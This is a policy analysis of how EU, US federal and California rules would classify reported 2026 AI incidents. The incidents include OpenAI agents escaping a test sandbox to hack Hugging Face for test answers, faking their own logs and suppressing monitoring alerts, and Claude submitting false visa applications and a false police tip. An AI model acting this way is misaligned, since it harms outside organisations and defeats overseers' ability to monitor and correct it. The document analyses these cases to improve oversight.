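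Article 55 also uses the term "serious incident", which the Act defines only for AI systems, and a model is just one component of a system. The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) apply the four kinds of harm to models as well. They also add serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks and the exfiltration of a model's parameters, even if no harm has followed. The Commission reasoned that such breaches may affect providers' other duties under Article 55 to assess systemic risks and protect their models. A developer could object that a duty to secure a model is not a duty to report every failure to secure it. The guidelines "reflect the Commission's interpretation" but are not legally binding, so EU courts could disagree.

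### Delay of the high-risk duty

EU legislators postponed the high-risk rules in July 2026, days before they were due to begin. According to Leaseurope, a trade body, the new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems inside products. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, attributes the postponement to delays in technical standards and in setting up the national bodies and procedures for checking compliance.

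The European Union's *Article 113*, as amended, delays the chapter that classifies systems as high-risk and sets out their providers' main obligations. Article 73 is in a different chapter, so it appears to have taken effect on 2 August 2026 as planned. But no system legally counts as high-risk until the classification rules apply, so until then no provider has a duty to report under Article 73.

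The guidance has also stalled. Feedback closed on 7 November 2025, according to the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025). The Commission still presented the text as a draft in late May 2026 and does not appear to have finalised it since. Several lists in the draft end in placeholders for examples. The Commission had invited comments on the overlap with other reporting regimes, but companies also raised a more basic problem. While the consultation was open, the law firm DLA Piper (2025) reported broad industry criticism of the undefined and vague terms in Article 3(49). The draft clarifies the health category, but "large scale" would be another vague term for companies to interpret.

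### The Code of Practice

Article 55 is already in force, and most of the detail on how to comply with it comes from the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Independent experts wrote this voluntary code, and the European Commission published it in July 2025. The incident rules are in Commitment 9 of the code's *Safety & Security Chapter*. The table compares them with the two articles.

| | Article 73 | Article 55 | Code of Practice |
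|---|---|---|---|
| Binds | Providers of high-risk systems | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Providers of such models that sign |
| Causal link | Established or reasonably likely; suspected, for a death | Not specified | Established, or suspected with reasonable likelihood |
| Deadline runs from | Awareness of the serious incident | Not specified | Awareness of the model's involvement |
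| Critical infrastructure | 2 days | Without undue delay | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | Not listed | Without undue delay, if the Commission's reading is right | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days | Without undue delay | 10 days |
| Other listed harms | 15 days, or 2 for a widespread infringement | Without undue delay | 15 days |

The cybersecurity category goes furthest beyond Article 3(49). It expressly includes exfiltration of model weights. The Code defines this as access to the weights, or their transfer from secure storage, by an unauthorised person or by the model itself. A signatory whose model weights were stolen would have five days from learning of the theft to tell the AI Office, whereas California would require a report only once the theft had led to an injury.

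In the invented password test, the agent reached only a practice copy of a database, which is hard to call a serious breach. If the same password had opened the store that holds the model's weights, and the agent had accessed them, the developer would have to report it even if no copy left the company. If an engineer read the log on 4 March, the report would be due by 9 March.

Whether other breaches count is less clear. The Code does not define a "serious cybersecurity breach", and it includes "cyberattacks" without distinguishing attacks on the developer from attacks by its model. The Commission's guidelines refer to breaches "related to the model or its physical infrastructure", which suggests attacks on the developer. But the Code covers breaches that the model's involvement led to, which fits a model that breaks into another company. A cautious signatory would report both attacks on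 itself and attacks by its model.

The word "involvement" also avoids a difficulty with malfunctions. The Commission's draft defines a malfunction as a failure to perform as intended or as the technical documentation states, and describes an incident as an unplanned deviation in performance. These definitions suit a scan reader, which has a single task, but fit a general-purpose model poorly. If a model accurately explains how to poison someone and the user then poisons someone, the model may have performed as its developer built it to. Under the Code, it is enough that the model's involvement led directly or indirectly to the death.

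Signatories also commit to looking for incidents by reviewing sources such as police and media reports, social media posts and research papers, and to telling users and other companies how to report incidents to them. This makes it harder for a developer to avoid a reporting deadline by staying unaware of an incident.

A first report must cover the dates, the harm, the chain of events and the model's involvement, but the root-cause analysis can come later. Developers then update the AI Office at least every four weeks and file a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. They must include any pattern they can reasonably connect to the incident, such as data on near misses. A near miss alone does not require a report, so the AI Office would see such data only after a serious incident.

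The Commission issued a form for these reports on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. The law firm act legal remarks in *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* that one would expect a field showing whether a report is initial, intermediate or final. Latham & Watkins, another law firm, makes the more serious criticism that the Code leaves the criteria for reporting serious incidents open and so gives providers some leeway. That is fair for the harms the Code takes from Article 3(49), since it adds deadlines to them without defining "serious", but less fair for stolen weights.

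### Models that are not yet on the market

The Code applies throughout a model's lifecycle, including development before release, but the Act may not cover that stage. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026) ("When unreleased AI models come into the law's view"), a Chinese legal commentary, quotes this exclusion and describes it as a structural gap, because frontier models can cause harm while developers are still testing them.

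The Commission could answer that the exclusion is for prototypes, and that the Act already covers a model on its way to market during its final tests. That argument is weaker for a model the company never means to release. Herbosch recounts that OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face breach, which OpenAI's models carried out during an internal test. But *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) suggests that the Act may not have required that report.

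### Signatories and enforcement

By August 2025 the Code's signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains the incident rules. Meta refused to sign. A company that does not sign must still comply with Article 55, and the Commission expects it to explain how it does so by other means.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €10 billion in turnover, the maximum would be €300 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California. The Commission may reduce a fine for a company that has carried out its commitments under the Code. For models that were on the market before 2 August 2025, providers have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

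The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Huxiu reports more than 30 recipients, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) connected the inquiry to agents from OpenAI and Anthropic that had hacked outside organisations. The AI Office had judged the two companies' voluntarily disclosed documents insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of the Euronews story, *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). A request for information lets the AI Office examine an incident without first settling whether the developer had a duty to report it, and is not a finding that the company broke the law.

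### Which terms a regulator could check

Some of the EU's terms depend on facts that a regulator could check in records, others on judgments about which two honest readers would disagree, and most on both.

| Term | Facts a regulator could check | Judgment that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Death | The death certificate | Whether an AI system contributed |
| Serious harm to health | Hospital admissions and treatment | How far a psychological illness limits daily life |
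| Irreversible disruption | Destroyed equipment, lost records | How long a repair can take before the damage counts as irreversible |
| Infringement of rights | The system's decisions about different groups | What counts as "significant" and "large scale" |
| Serious harm to property | Repair cost as a share of the price | Whether a small absolute loss can be serious |
| Exfiltration of weights | Access logs for the storage | Very little, if the logs are complete |
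| Other serious cybersecurity breach | Which systems an intruder reached | What makes the breach serious |
| Reasonable likelihood of a causal link | What staff knew, and when | How strong their suspicion had to be |

Exfiltration is the easiest category to check because it happens inside the developer's own systems. The other categories require someone to connect a harm to a model's output, and often one organisation knows about the harm while another has the output. Suppose the scan software ran on a general-purpose model from another company. The hospital would know that the patient died, the software company would have the scan and the wrong result, and the model's developer might have only one request record among millions. Each could truthfully deny knowing of a serious incident until one of them contacted the others.

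## Rules triggered by model behaviour before any harm

A rule that depends on what the model did can avoid much of this tracing. The organisation that ran the model usually has the record of its actions, so it can report without finding out what later happened to anyone else. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, US federal guidance dated 16 October 2026, contains a definition of this type. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote it mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision. The agencies call these "super intelligence" agents, using the Trump administration's preferred term for AI.

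Johnson (2026) reports in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* that models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta escaped their test environments and hacked real organisations in the summer before the guidance was issued. All ten practices in the guidance are voluntary.

### What makes an event a control incident

A control incident occurs when one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise limits set by the operator. The limits can be explicit or implicit policies, controls or security measures, but they must serve to define the task or ensure human oversight. The actions can happen during development, evaluation or ordinary use.

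The agencies do not define "significant". They state that a control incident may or may not affect an outside party, so a developer cannot call an action insignificant merely because it stayed inside the company. The agencies list severity scores as future work and, for now, ask each organisation to set its own criteria.

An action is "uninstructed" if neither the operator nor an adversary directed the agent to take it. Read literally, that covers most of what an agent does. An engineer who asks for a database repair does not direct the agent to open a particular file or run a particular search. If a general instruction covered every step the task needs, an agent that logs in as an administrator to finish the job could also count as instructed. The word therefore excludes little by itself, and the requirement that the action compromise a limit separates incidents from ordinary steps.

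That requirement covers unwritten limits because no operator can list everything an agent should not do. As a result, a company can decide after an embarrassing event that the agent broke an implicit rule, or that no such rule existed.

The guidance's examples of possible control incidents include an agent exploiting a misconfiguration that a person introduced, so in the invented password test it would not matter that an employee left the password in a settings file. Other examples are moving physical machinery, contacting outsiders and making financial transactions without authorization.

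The definition also covers limits set by the operator, whoever that is. If a bank's agent deleted entries from the bank's own logs, the bank would presumably be the operator and the deletion could be a control incident, even though California's deception category would not cover it. However, the agencies do not define "operator" or make clear whether the bank or the developer should notify the government. NIST's bulletin of 2 November, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), lists clarifying the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users as future work.

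### Attackers and near misses

The guidance treats an action as instructed if an attacker directed it. Its examples are prompt injection, in which someone plants commands in material the agent will read, and a model deliberately built to misbehave on a hidden signal. Hoefer defends this exclusion by arguing that an agent crossing a boundary by itself and an agent manipulated by an outsider can produce similar headlines but are very different events. They also need different fixes, so mixing them would make the reports less useful.

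A developer cannot classify an event until it knows whether planted text caused the agent's action, which may take weeks to establish. Some events will result from both planted text and the agent's own behaviour. Suppose a malicious web page tells an agent to download a file, and the agent then disables a monitor that blocks the download. The attacker directed only the download, so the better reading is that disabling the monitor can be a control incident even though the download cannot.

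A near miss is an occurrence that did not become a control incident but created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. The guidance defines a near miss in relation to a breach of control, whereas the OECD defines a "hazard" in relation to harm. The password test would therefore be a completed control incident if the login was significant, even though it caused no harm. It would have been a near miss if the agent had tried the password and found that it had expired.

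"Reasonably foreseeable" could make this category very large. The same document tells developers to expect agents to find and exploit misconfigurations often. If so, a breach is foreseeable whenever an agent can reach a misconfiguration, and a cautious developer could record a near miss each time.

### Anthropic's October disclosures

A week before the guidance appeared, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which sorted the actions of its Claude models into four categories: exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting sensitive forms on real websites, working around a restriction to reach data behind a token or a fee, and using link-shortening services to get around limits in Claude's web tool. Anthropic judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact" and were much less severe than the hacking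 incidents it had reported in July and September.

The visa applications fit the definition fairly well. Nobody directed the model to the live State Department site, and its task was limited to the practice copy of the form. Whether the filings were significant is debatable. The department processed none of them, and its systems were not compromised. But the model made 20 false filings with a government, and Hoefer thinks the case closely resembles the guidance's control incident. The definition refers to an occurrence in which agents take "actions", in the plural, so a developer could probably report all 20 together.

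The false police tip is a harder case. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had set Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page had a form for tips about an unsolved homicide in Philadelphia. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" nearby, although the site described no suspect. Police software or staff flagged the message as spam, and nobody passed it on for investigation.

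Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's report on the instructions Claude had been given. The company had forbidden logins, new accounts, purchases, the use of personal data and anything destructive, "but the instructions did not rule out form submissions". Unless a false tip counts as destructive, the model broke no written rule. It also had broad freedom to choose its own tasks. The event is a control incident only because the definition includes implicit limits. Anthropic implicitly acknowledged such a limit by listing the case among forms that Claude submitted "when it should not have".

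Anthropic's other categories raise different problems. Someone else's website imposed the token or fee requirement that protected the data, so evading it compromised the operator's limits only if Anthropic implicitly expected Claude to respect other people's barriers. With the link shorteners, the model clearly got around a restriction on its own tool, but that seems to matter little unless a shortened link led somewhere dangerous.

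### Small changes of wording

The NSA (2026) announced the guidance on 20 October in a press release that describes control incidents differently, as significant actions "with real-world impacts that are outside of the user's intent". This description requires real-world impact, which the guidance expressly does not require. It also drops the guidance's exclusion for attackers, because a hijacked agent acts outside its user's intent too. The guidance should prevail over a summary of it, but a company that read only the press release might not report an internal breach.

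The guidance also reproduces the federal definition of a cybersecurity incident, which covers an occurrence that jeopardizes information or a computer system without lawful authority, and any violation, or imminent threat of violation, of law, security policies or acceptable use policies. The agencies describe a computer system as the target of a cybersecurity incident and an AI system as the source of a control incident. The same event can be both a cybersecurity incident and a control incident.

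| Event | Control incident in the guidance | NSA's summary | Federal cybersecurity incident | California's critical safety incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 visa applications on a live site | Yes, if significant | Probably | Arguable, as a breach of law or of the site's rules | No |
| False tip to police | Yes, if significant, through an implicit limit | Probably | Arguable, on the same ground | No |
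| Link shorteners used to evade a tool's limits | Only if significant | Only if the links had outside effects | Arguable, as a breach of security policy | No |
| Administrator login in the password test | Only if significant | Probably not | Yes, as a breach of security policy | No |
| Planted text makes an agent email out customer records | No | Yes | Yes | No |

The invented 15-day rule based severity on whether the model got past a security control. This criterion is easier to apply than "significant", and it would cover the password test and the commands run on a server. But it would miss the two events that drew the most attention in October, because the visa and tip forms were open to the public and the models had no security control to get past.

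### When each event happened, and who heard when

The State Department received one of the visa applications in May and 19 in August, according to an Axios report relayed by Aydogan (2026) in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*. The table separates the dates for the two October cases and for an earlier one, in which a Claude model gained unauthorized access to an outside organisation's systems.

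| Event | Occurred | Detected | Affected party told |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visa applications | May and August 2026 | Aydogan gives no date | 8 October |
| False police tip | 18 July | Late September | Early October |
| Access to an outside system by an early Claude Opus 4.6 | January 2026 | August | By 9 September |

The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the authorities criticized Anthropic for taking two months to report the tip. The tip was detected about ten weeks after the model sent it, and notice followed perhaps a week or two later, so even a 72-hour deadline running from detection would have shortened only the second delay.

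Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains how the January case went unnoticed. The company first used AI agents to search roughly 141,000 transcripts (records of what a model did in a run), but the search missed a set of runs that also had internet access. The company found these runs in August while gathering transcripts for METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, selected 9.2 million transcripts for Claude to review.

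That search found no further cases "of similar or worse severity". A month later, Anthropic disclosed the visa filings and the false tip. The two statements are compatible because Anthropic considers these cases less severe, but a reader of the September report could easily have concluded that the models had done nothing else worth mentioning. A severity threshold therefore affects what a company tells the public as well as what it tells a regulator.

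### The White House demand

The visa filings prompted a stronger statement from the White House. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reported on 9 October that the administration was taking a more active stance after Anthropic disclosed incidents involving government systems. The administration's new task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told AI developers to disclose incidents involving their models immediately and to remedy any harm quickly. Aydogan adds that the force called this a national security obligation, not a voluntary step, but specified no penalties or means of enforcement. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) calls the instruction the force's first "action".

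The force formally adopted its charter on 15 October (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). According to Hoefer, the force also asked Emil Michael, the War Department's under secretary for research, to design a way for companies to report breaches, hacks and other incidents. It warned the companies that a "failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The next day the three agencies published their guidance, under which notifying the government is voluntary.

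The demand and the guidance also differ in scope. Hoefer reports that the force is interested in jailbreaks, in which a user tricks a model into ignoring its safeguards. Jailbreaks would not count as control incidents under the guidance because the model's actions are instructed. The word "immediately" also needs a defined starting point. From the police's point of view, Anthropic would have been ten weeks late even if it had told them within an hour of finding the false tip.

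Hoefer notes that the guidance creates channels for developers to share incidents and near misses with NIST, the NSA and CISA. It is unclear how those channels will fit with Michael's process. Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, points out that CISA is not on the task force and cites experts who think the omission could hamper its work with operators of critical infrastructure.

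The task force met again on 12 November, but the discussion reported in the press was about infrastructure companies rather than AI developers. *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026), a Reuters story in The Express Tribune, says members considered how these companies could describe attacks on them without fear of legal consequences. Constantin (2026), in *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting*, notes that the US law underlying the sharing of cyber threat information was due to expire in December. A power company's report of an attack by an AI agent may help the government find an incident, but it neither creates nor removes any duty for the agent's developer. As of mid-November, the task force had made a demand and assigned an official to design a process, but there appeared to be no published definition, deadline or penalty that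 would make the demand a binding reporting rule.

### Vagueness, volume and early warning

If the government made the guidance's definition binding, developers would object that they could not apply it consistently and that it would produce too many reports to handle. Some evidence supports the second objection. Johnson writes that many researchers at the frontier companies think hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes may have happened over the summer. METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress that the companies rely almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor their models during tests, because people cannot read that much data. If one in 10,000 of the transcripts that Claude reviewed for Anthropic had contained a small breach, that single search would have given the company 920 events to assess.

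The word "significant" is meant to limit the number of reports, and it can, but each company would interpret it differently. One might report every time a model evades a tool's limits, and another only break-ins at outside organisations. The first would look more dangerous in any published comparison, although it might only have been more candid. Companies would therefore have a reason to raise their thresholds, and a regulator that saw only the reports could not tell whether a company had fewer incidents to report because its model was safer or because its threshold was higher.

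"Uninstructed" causes fewer problems in practice. The visa case is clear on this point, and the tip is uncertain mainly because Anthropic's instructions were so broad. A developer can reduce such doubts by writing clearer limits. But a company might instead keep its instructions vague so that its agent has fewer explicit rules to break, which is the best argument for keeping implicit limits in the definition. The term is harder to apply when an operator tells an agent to attack a simulated network and a mistake connects the agent to a real one. Anthropic's four earlier hacking incidents happened in tests of this general kind, where a misconfiguration gave internet access to models that had been told they were in a simulation. The operator in such a case directs an attack, but not on the real target, and the definition does not settle whether that attack counts as uninstructed.

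The dates of the visa filings make the best case for early warning. One application was filed in May and 19 more in August. If Anthropic had noticed the first one and fixed the cause, it might have prevented the others. A rule based on deaths or billion-dollar losses would not have required a report in either month. Hoefer argues more generally that a collection of near misses can reveal what repeatedly comes close to failing, and which alarming behaviour in tests seldom leads to harm. Anthropic's response supports him to some extent, because events that hurt nobody were enough to justify a substantial precaution. Bot Mutiny reports that the company turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably caught such behaviour.

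However, that precaution followed from the company's own discovery and did not depend on telling the government. A report adds value by letting others act. The State Department could check for more false filings, and other developers could test whether their agents also leave a broken practice page for the real one. Those benefits are considerable for an agent that reaches a government website but slight for one more shortened link. The objection about volume is therefore strong against requiring a separate, immediate report for every breached limit. It is much weaker against requiring prompt reports of agents that act on outside systems and a periodic count of other breaches.

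## The 2026 Hugging Face breach tested against each definition

In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. The break-in injured nobody and did limited financial damage, but OpenAI called it unprecedented. Whether OpenAI had to report it therefore depends on whether a rule is based on severe harm or on a model's behaviour.

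### From the test to the disclosure

OpenAI was measuring how well several models could hack. It switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks, because they would have hidden what the models could do, and confined the agents to a sandbox, an isolated computing environment without internet access. Some agents escaped and entered Hugging Face's servers over the weekend of 11 July. OpenAI (2026) concluded that they were looking for the answers to the test and had inferred that Hugging Face might store them. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that about 1,200 agents had found a message board that agents had improvised inside OpenAI's systems, and that about 700 joined the attack.

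Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), issued on 16 July, reports unauthorized access to some internal datasets and several credentials, but no tampering with its public models. The company determined from more than 17,000 logged events that an autonomous agent system had carried out the attack, but it did not know whose model the system used.

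OpenAI supplied that fact on 21 July. Its fuller account in August, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), describes several earlier signs. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet against the rules. On 5 July, after an outage, security staff opened an incident and closed off some of the access the agents had gained, but the response leaders did not know what the message board meant, and testing resumed. On 19 July, a security alert prompted an investigation, which linked the agents to Hugging Face the next day.

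California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, gives a different version of the discovery. He alleges in the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. If the breach was a critical safety incident under SB 53 and OpenAI discovered it on 20 July, the report was due by 4 August. The May sightings could not have started the reporting period because the break-in had not yet happened, but they would have mattered under a rule that made an escape itself reportable.

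### SB 53, condition by condition

Later in July, Arnold and Llerena (2026) examined California's four categories in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* and concluded that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report. Three categories do not apply because they require injury or mass harm, though two of them otherwise describe the event well. OpenAI lost control of its agents, and the conduct listed in the law's definition of catastrophic risk includes a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. If the break-in had injured one person, OpenAI would probably have had to report it.

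The remaining question is whether the agents deceived the developer. They bypassed restrictions and tried to pass OpenAI's test with stolen answers. Arnold and Llerena accept that this may be deceptive, but they also offer a more innocent reading, in which the agents used every available means of solving the task. In July, the public had no information about whether the agents had tried to hide their actions.

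METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety research group, published an independent investigation on 26 August that provided better evidence. According to Mission Local, METR found that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. Faking a log is deceptive on almost any definition, but SB 53 also requires the deception to be aimed at the developer's controls or monitoring. OpenAI found that agents often reasoned about how to satisfy the program that graded the test. If an agent faked a log only to fool the grader, it deceived OpenAI, but the deception was not necessarily aimed at OpenAI's monitoring.

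The deception must also happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit it, and published readings conflict on whether this exclusion applies. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* treats the law as excluding the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena think the exclusion arguably does not apply, because OpenAI designed the test to elicit hacking in a controlled environment, not deception of OpenAI or an attack on a real company. Their reading is closer to the text, which excludes only an evaluation designed to elicit "this behavior". Some of the misconduct also happened outside any evaluation. OpenAI's timeline places the first message on the improvised board in a training run on 12 May, so the exclusion would not cover any deception during that run on either reading.

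Arnold and Llerena expect the last condition, a materially increased catastrophic risk, to be the hardest to meet. They consider this break-in far removed from mass casualties. They also note that most capability improvements increase the potential consequences of a model's actions, so greater hacking ability cannot be enough to meet the condition by itself.

OpenAI's own statements suggest that the breach gave the company evidence that its models are more dangerous than it could previously show. In July it wrote that the incident implied that hacking abilities seen in tests also work in real-world settings, and in August it called the breach a "warning shot". But SB 53 refers to deception that happens in a manner that demonstrates the increased risk, and most of the evidence of danger comes from the hacking. The faked logs are narrower evidence that monitoring might miss the next attack.

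Arnold and Llerena think the law gets the order wrong by requiring all these conditions to hold before a developer must report. Officials need information from the developer to judge whether a model was deceptive or has become riskier, but the developer owes them a report only if both are true. The evidence about the logs, for example, became public five weeks after OpenAI's first statement, through an investigation that OpenAI had agreed to.

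### California's ruling and its critics

At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, testified that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53. That statement leaves unclear which condition was not met. The absence of injuries rules out three categories, but the office must also have concluded that the deception category did not apply. It took that position 16 days before OpenAI and the outside investigators published their reports. The position was defensible on the evidence then available, but the faked logs weaken it.

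A spokesperson for the office told Mission Local that legislators did not mean SB 53 to cover "every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company". That describes the law fairly, and the limit is sensible for ordinary incidents, such as a criminal stealing employees' passwords. It is harder to defend in this case, because the developer's own models carried out the attack and the developer did not notice for a week. A spokesperson for Governor Newsom argued that the law "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs", but its annual review of definitions does not include the definition of an incident.

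At the hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, called it "no secret" that no frontier company met the law's thresholds for an incident report when the law passed. She added that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with it. If no reports were filed, outsiders couldn't tell whether no model could do anything reportable or every company was ignoring the law.

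Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, told KQED in July that he still considered SB 53 strong. He later told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047 would have covered the breach, "given the multiple state pathways to trigger the bill". OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53, asked California in August to make the law stricter by requiring developers to monitor for such incidents during training and testing, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

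### The same facts under other definitions

Wiener is right that an incident could qualify as reportable under SB 1047 in several ways. Two fit the breach closely: a model acting autonomously other than at a user's request, and a critical failure of technical controls. The incident also had to increase the risk of a critical harm. The best argument that it did is that the agents obtained credentials with administrator-level access to parts of Hugging Face, and might have been able to tamper with software that other companies download. Hugging Face checked that software and found it clean, but the breach could still have increased the risk. SB 1047 would probably have covered the breach, though this is less certain than Wiener's comment suggests.

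New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature first passed it, required only evidence of an increased risk for an incident to be reportable. OpenAI's August account describes the incident as "evidence that, without proper safeguards," agents can work around technical controls and take dangerous actions that no human directed. That statement would have made it hard for OpenAI to argue that it did not have to report the incident to New York.

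The July 2025 draft of SB 53 would probably have covered the breach too. It included loss of control that damaged property, and Hugging Face had to rebuild the servers the agents had compromised. The draft also included deception of the developer, without requiring evidence that it increased risk, so the faked logs might have qualified by themselves.

The breach fits poorly with the four harms in the EU AI Act's definition of a serious incident. Nobody died or fell ill, and Hugging Face could repair the damage. The cost of rebuilding servers may or may not count as serious harm to property. If the stolen data included personal information, the breach might have infringed data-protection duties. On 16 July, Hugging Face was still checking whether the agents had reached customer data, and OpenAI later described the stolen data as "limited private data". These uncertainties help to explain why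 Herbosch considers the breach reportable while Fischer and Presta doubt it.

The European Commission's non-binding guidelines add serious cybersecurity breaches, but leave it unclear whether a model's attack on another company counts. That question is less important here because the agents also attacked OpenAI. By 19 July they had administrator access to one of its research clusters, which is a breach of the developer's own infrastructure.

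It is harder to say whether the Act covered the models. OpenAI describes the model mainly responsible as a research prototype that it never intended to release, and the Act excludes research models that are not on the market. But GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, and OpenAI distinguishes it from the "pre-release" model, which suggests that Sol was already on sale. If so, the exclusion would not remove the whole incident from the Act, because Sol agents copied private evaluation data from Hugging Face into a public dataset. The Code of Practice, which OpenAI signed, requires signatories to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that a model was involved. Counted from 20 July, that period ended on 25 July.

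The federal definition of a control incident did not exist until October, and reporting under it is voluntary, but it fits the breach best. The lack of internet access was an explicit limit, and an attack on another company's servers was clearly significant. The agents were told to hack, but only within the test. In the reasoning OpenAI published, one agent noted that attacking Hugging Face was "potentially outside intended scope". This makes the case clearer than the Anthropic tests in which models had been told that real targets were part of a simulation. Agents also took orders from one another, but that does not make their actions instructed, because another agent is neither the operator nor, in any ordinary sense, an adversary. The unauthorized internet access on 26 May, more than six weeks before the break-in, would probably have been a control incident too.

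In the table, "author" marks the present author's own reading of a text.

| Definition | Reportable? | Main reason | Whose reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53: three harm categories | No | No injury or mass harm | Arnold and Llerena |
| SB 53: deception category | No, according to the state; unclear, according to Arnold and Llerena | Increased catastrophic risk is hard to show | Office of Emergency Services; Arnold and Llerena |
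| SB 53 in July 2025 | Probably | Loss of control that damaged property | Author |
| SB 1047 | Probably | Autonomous action and failed controls, if they increased the risk of critical harm | Author; Wiener also thinks so |
| RAISE as first passed | Yes | OpenAI itself called the breach evidence of danger | Author |
| EU: the four listed harms | Doubtful | "Serious" is undefined, and the data taken may not have been personal | Author; Herbosch disagrees |
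| EU: Article 73 | No | The classification of high-risk systems does not yet apply | Author |
| EU: Commission guidelines and Code of Practice | Probably | Serious cybersecurity breach, partly by a model that seems to have been on the market | Author |
| Federal control incident | Yes, but voluntary | Significant uninstructed actions broke an explicit limit | Author |

### What surfaced later

The Hugging Face breach turned out to be one of many incidents, and they became known in very different ways.

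| Event | How it became known |
|---|---|
| An unreleased OpenAI model left its sandbox and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub | OpenAI disclosed it on 20 July |
| OpenAI agents hijacked a German website in May | Reuters reported it; OpenAI had not disclosed it |
| Models at Anthropic and Meta gained unauthorized access to outside organisations' systems | The companies publicized the incidents after OpenAI's disclosure |
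| OpenAI agents tried to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library | *The New York Times* reported it on 23 September |
| Models went beyond the scope of a UK government test 19 times | The UK AI Security Institute told OpenAI on 3 August |
| OpenAI lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing | OpenAI told the attorney general's office, and Bonta published the figure in November |

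Mission Local reports that SB 53 did not cover the German, Anthropic or Meta incidents either. The German case is the most troubling for a system meant to give early warning. It happened about two months before the Hugging Face attack, involved the same company, and became public only because journalists found it.

The British figure comes from an evaluator that reviewed one exercise in full. OpenAI says its GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for two of the 19 events and another company's models for the rest. The events took place inside simulated networks, so they are less serious than an attack on a real company. But such a count lets a regulator compare developers, which scattered press reports do not. KQED warned in July that a developer's silence did not mean it had no incidents to disclose, and named Meta among the companies that had revealed none. Meta's later disclosure confirmed the warning.

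One of the later findings fits SB 53's deception category better than the breach does. OpenAI said in early October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Suppressing an alert is plainly aimed at the developer's monitoring. If agents did this during ordinary work, the exclusion for evaluations would not apply. OpenAI could still argue that the behaviour did not materially increase catastrophic risk.

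Because the disclosure was voluntary, OpenAI could set its terms. Mission Local reports that METR and Redwood could examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to assess how well the company's safeguards worked or how it investigated the problem. Even so, the public learned far more from them than it would have from the short report that SB 53 requires. Arnold and Llerena list questions that such a report would leave open, including how hard the sandbox was to escape, how long OpenAI took to notice and whether it had seen similar incidents before.

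### The attorney general's lawsuit

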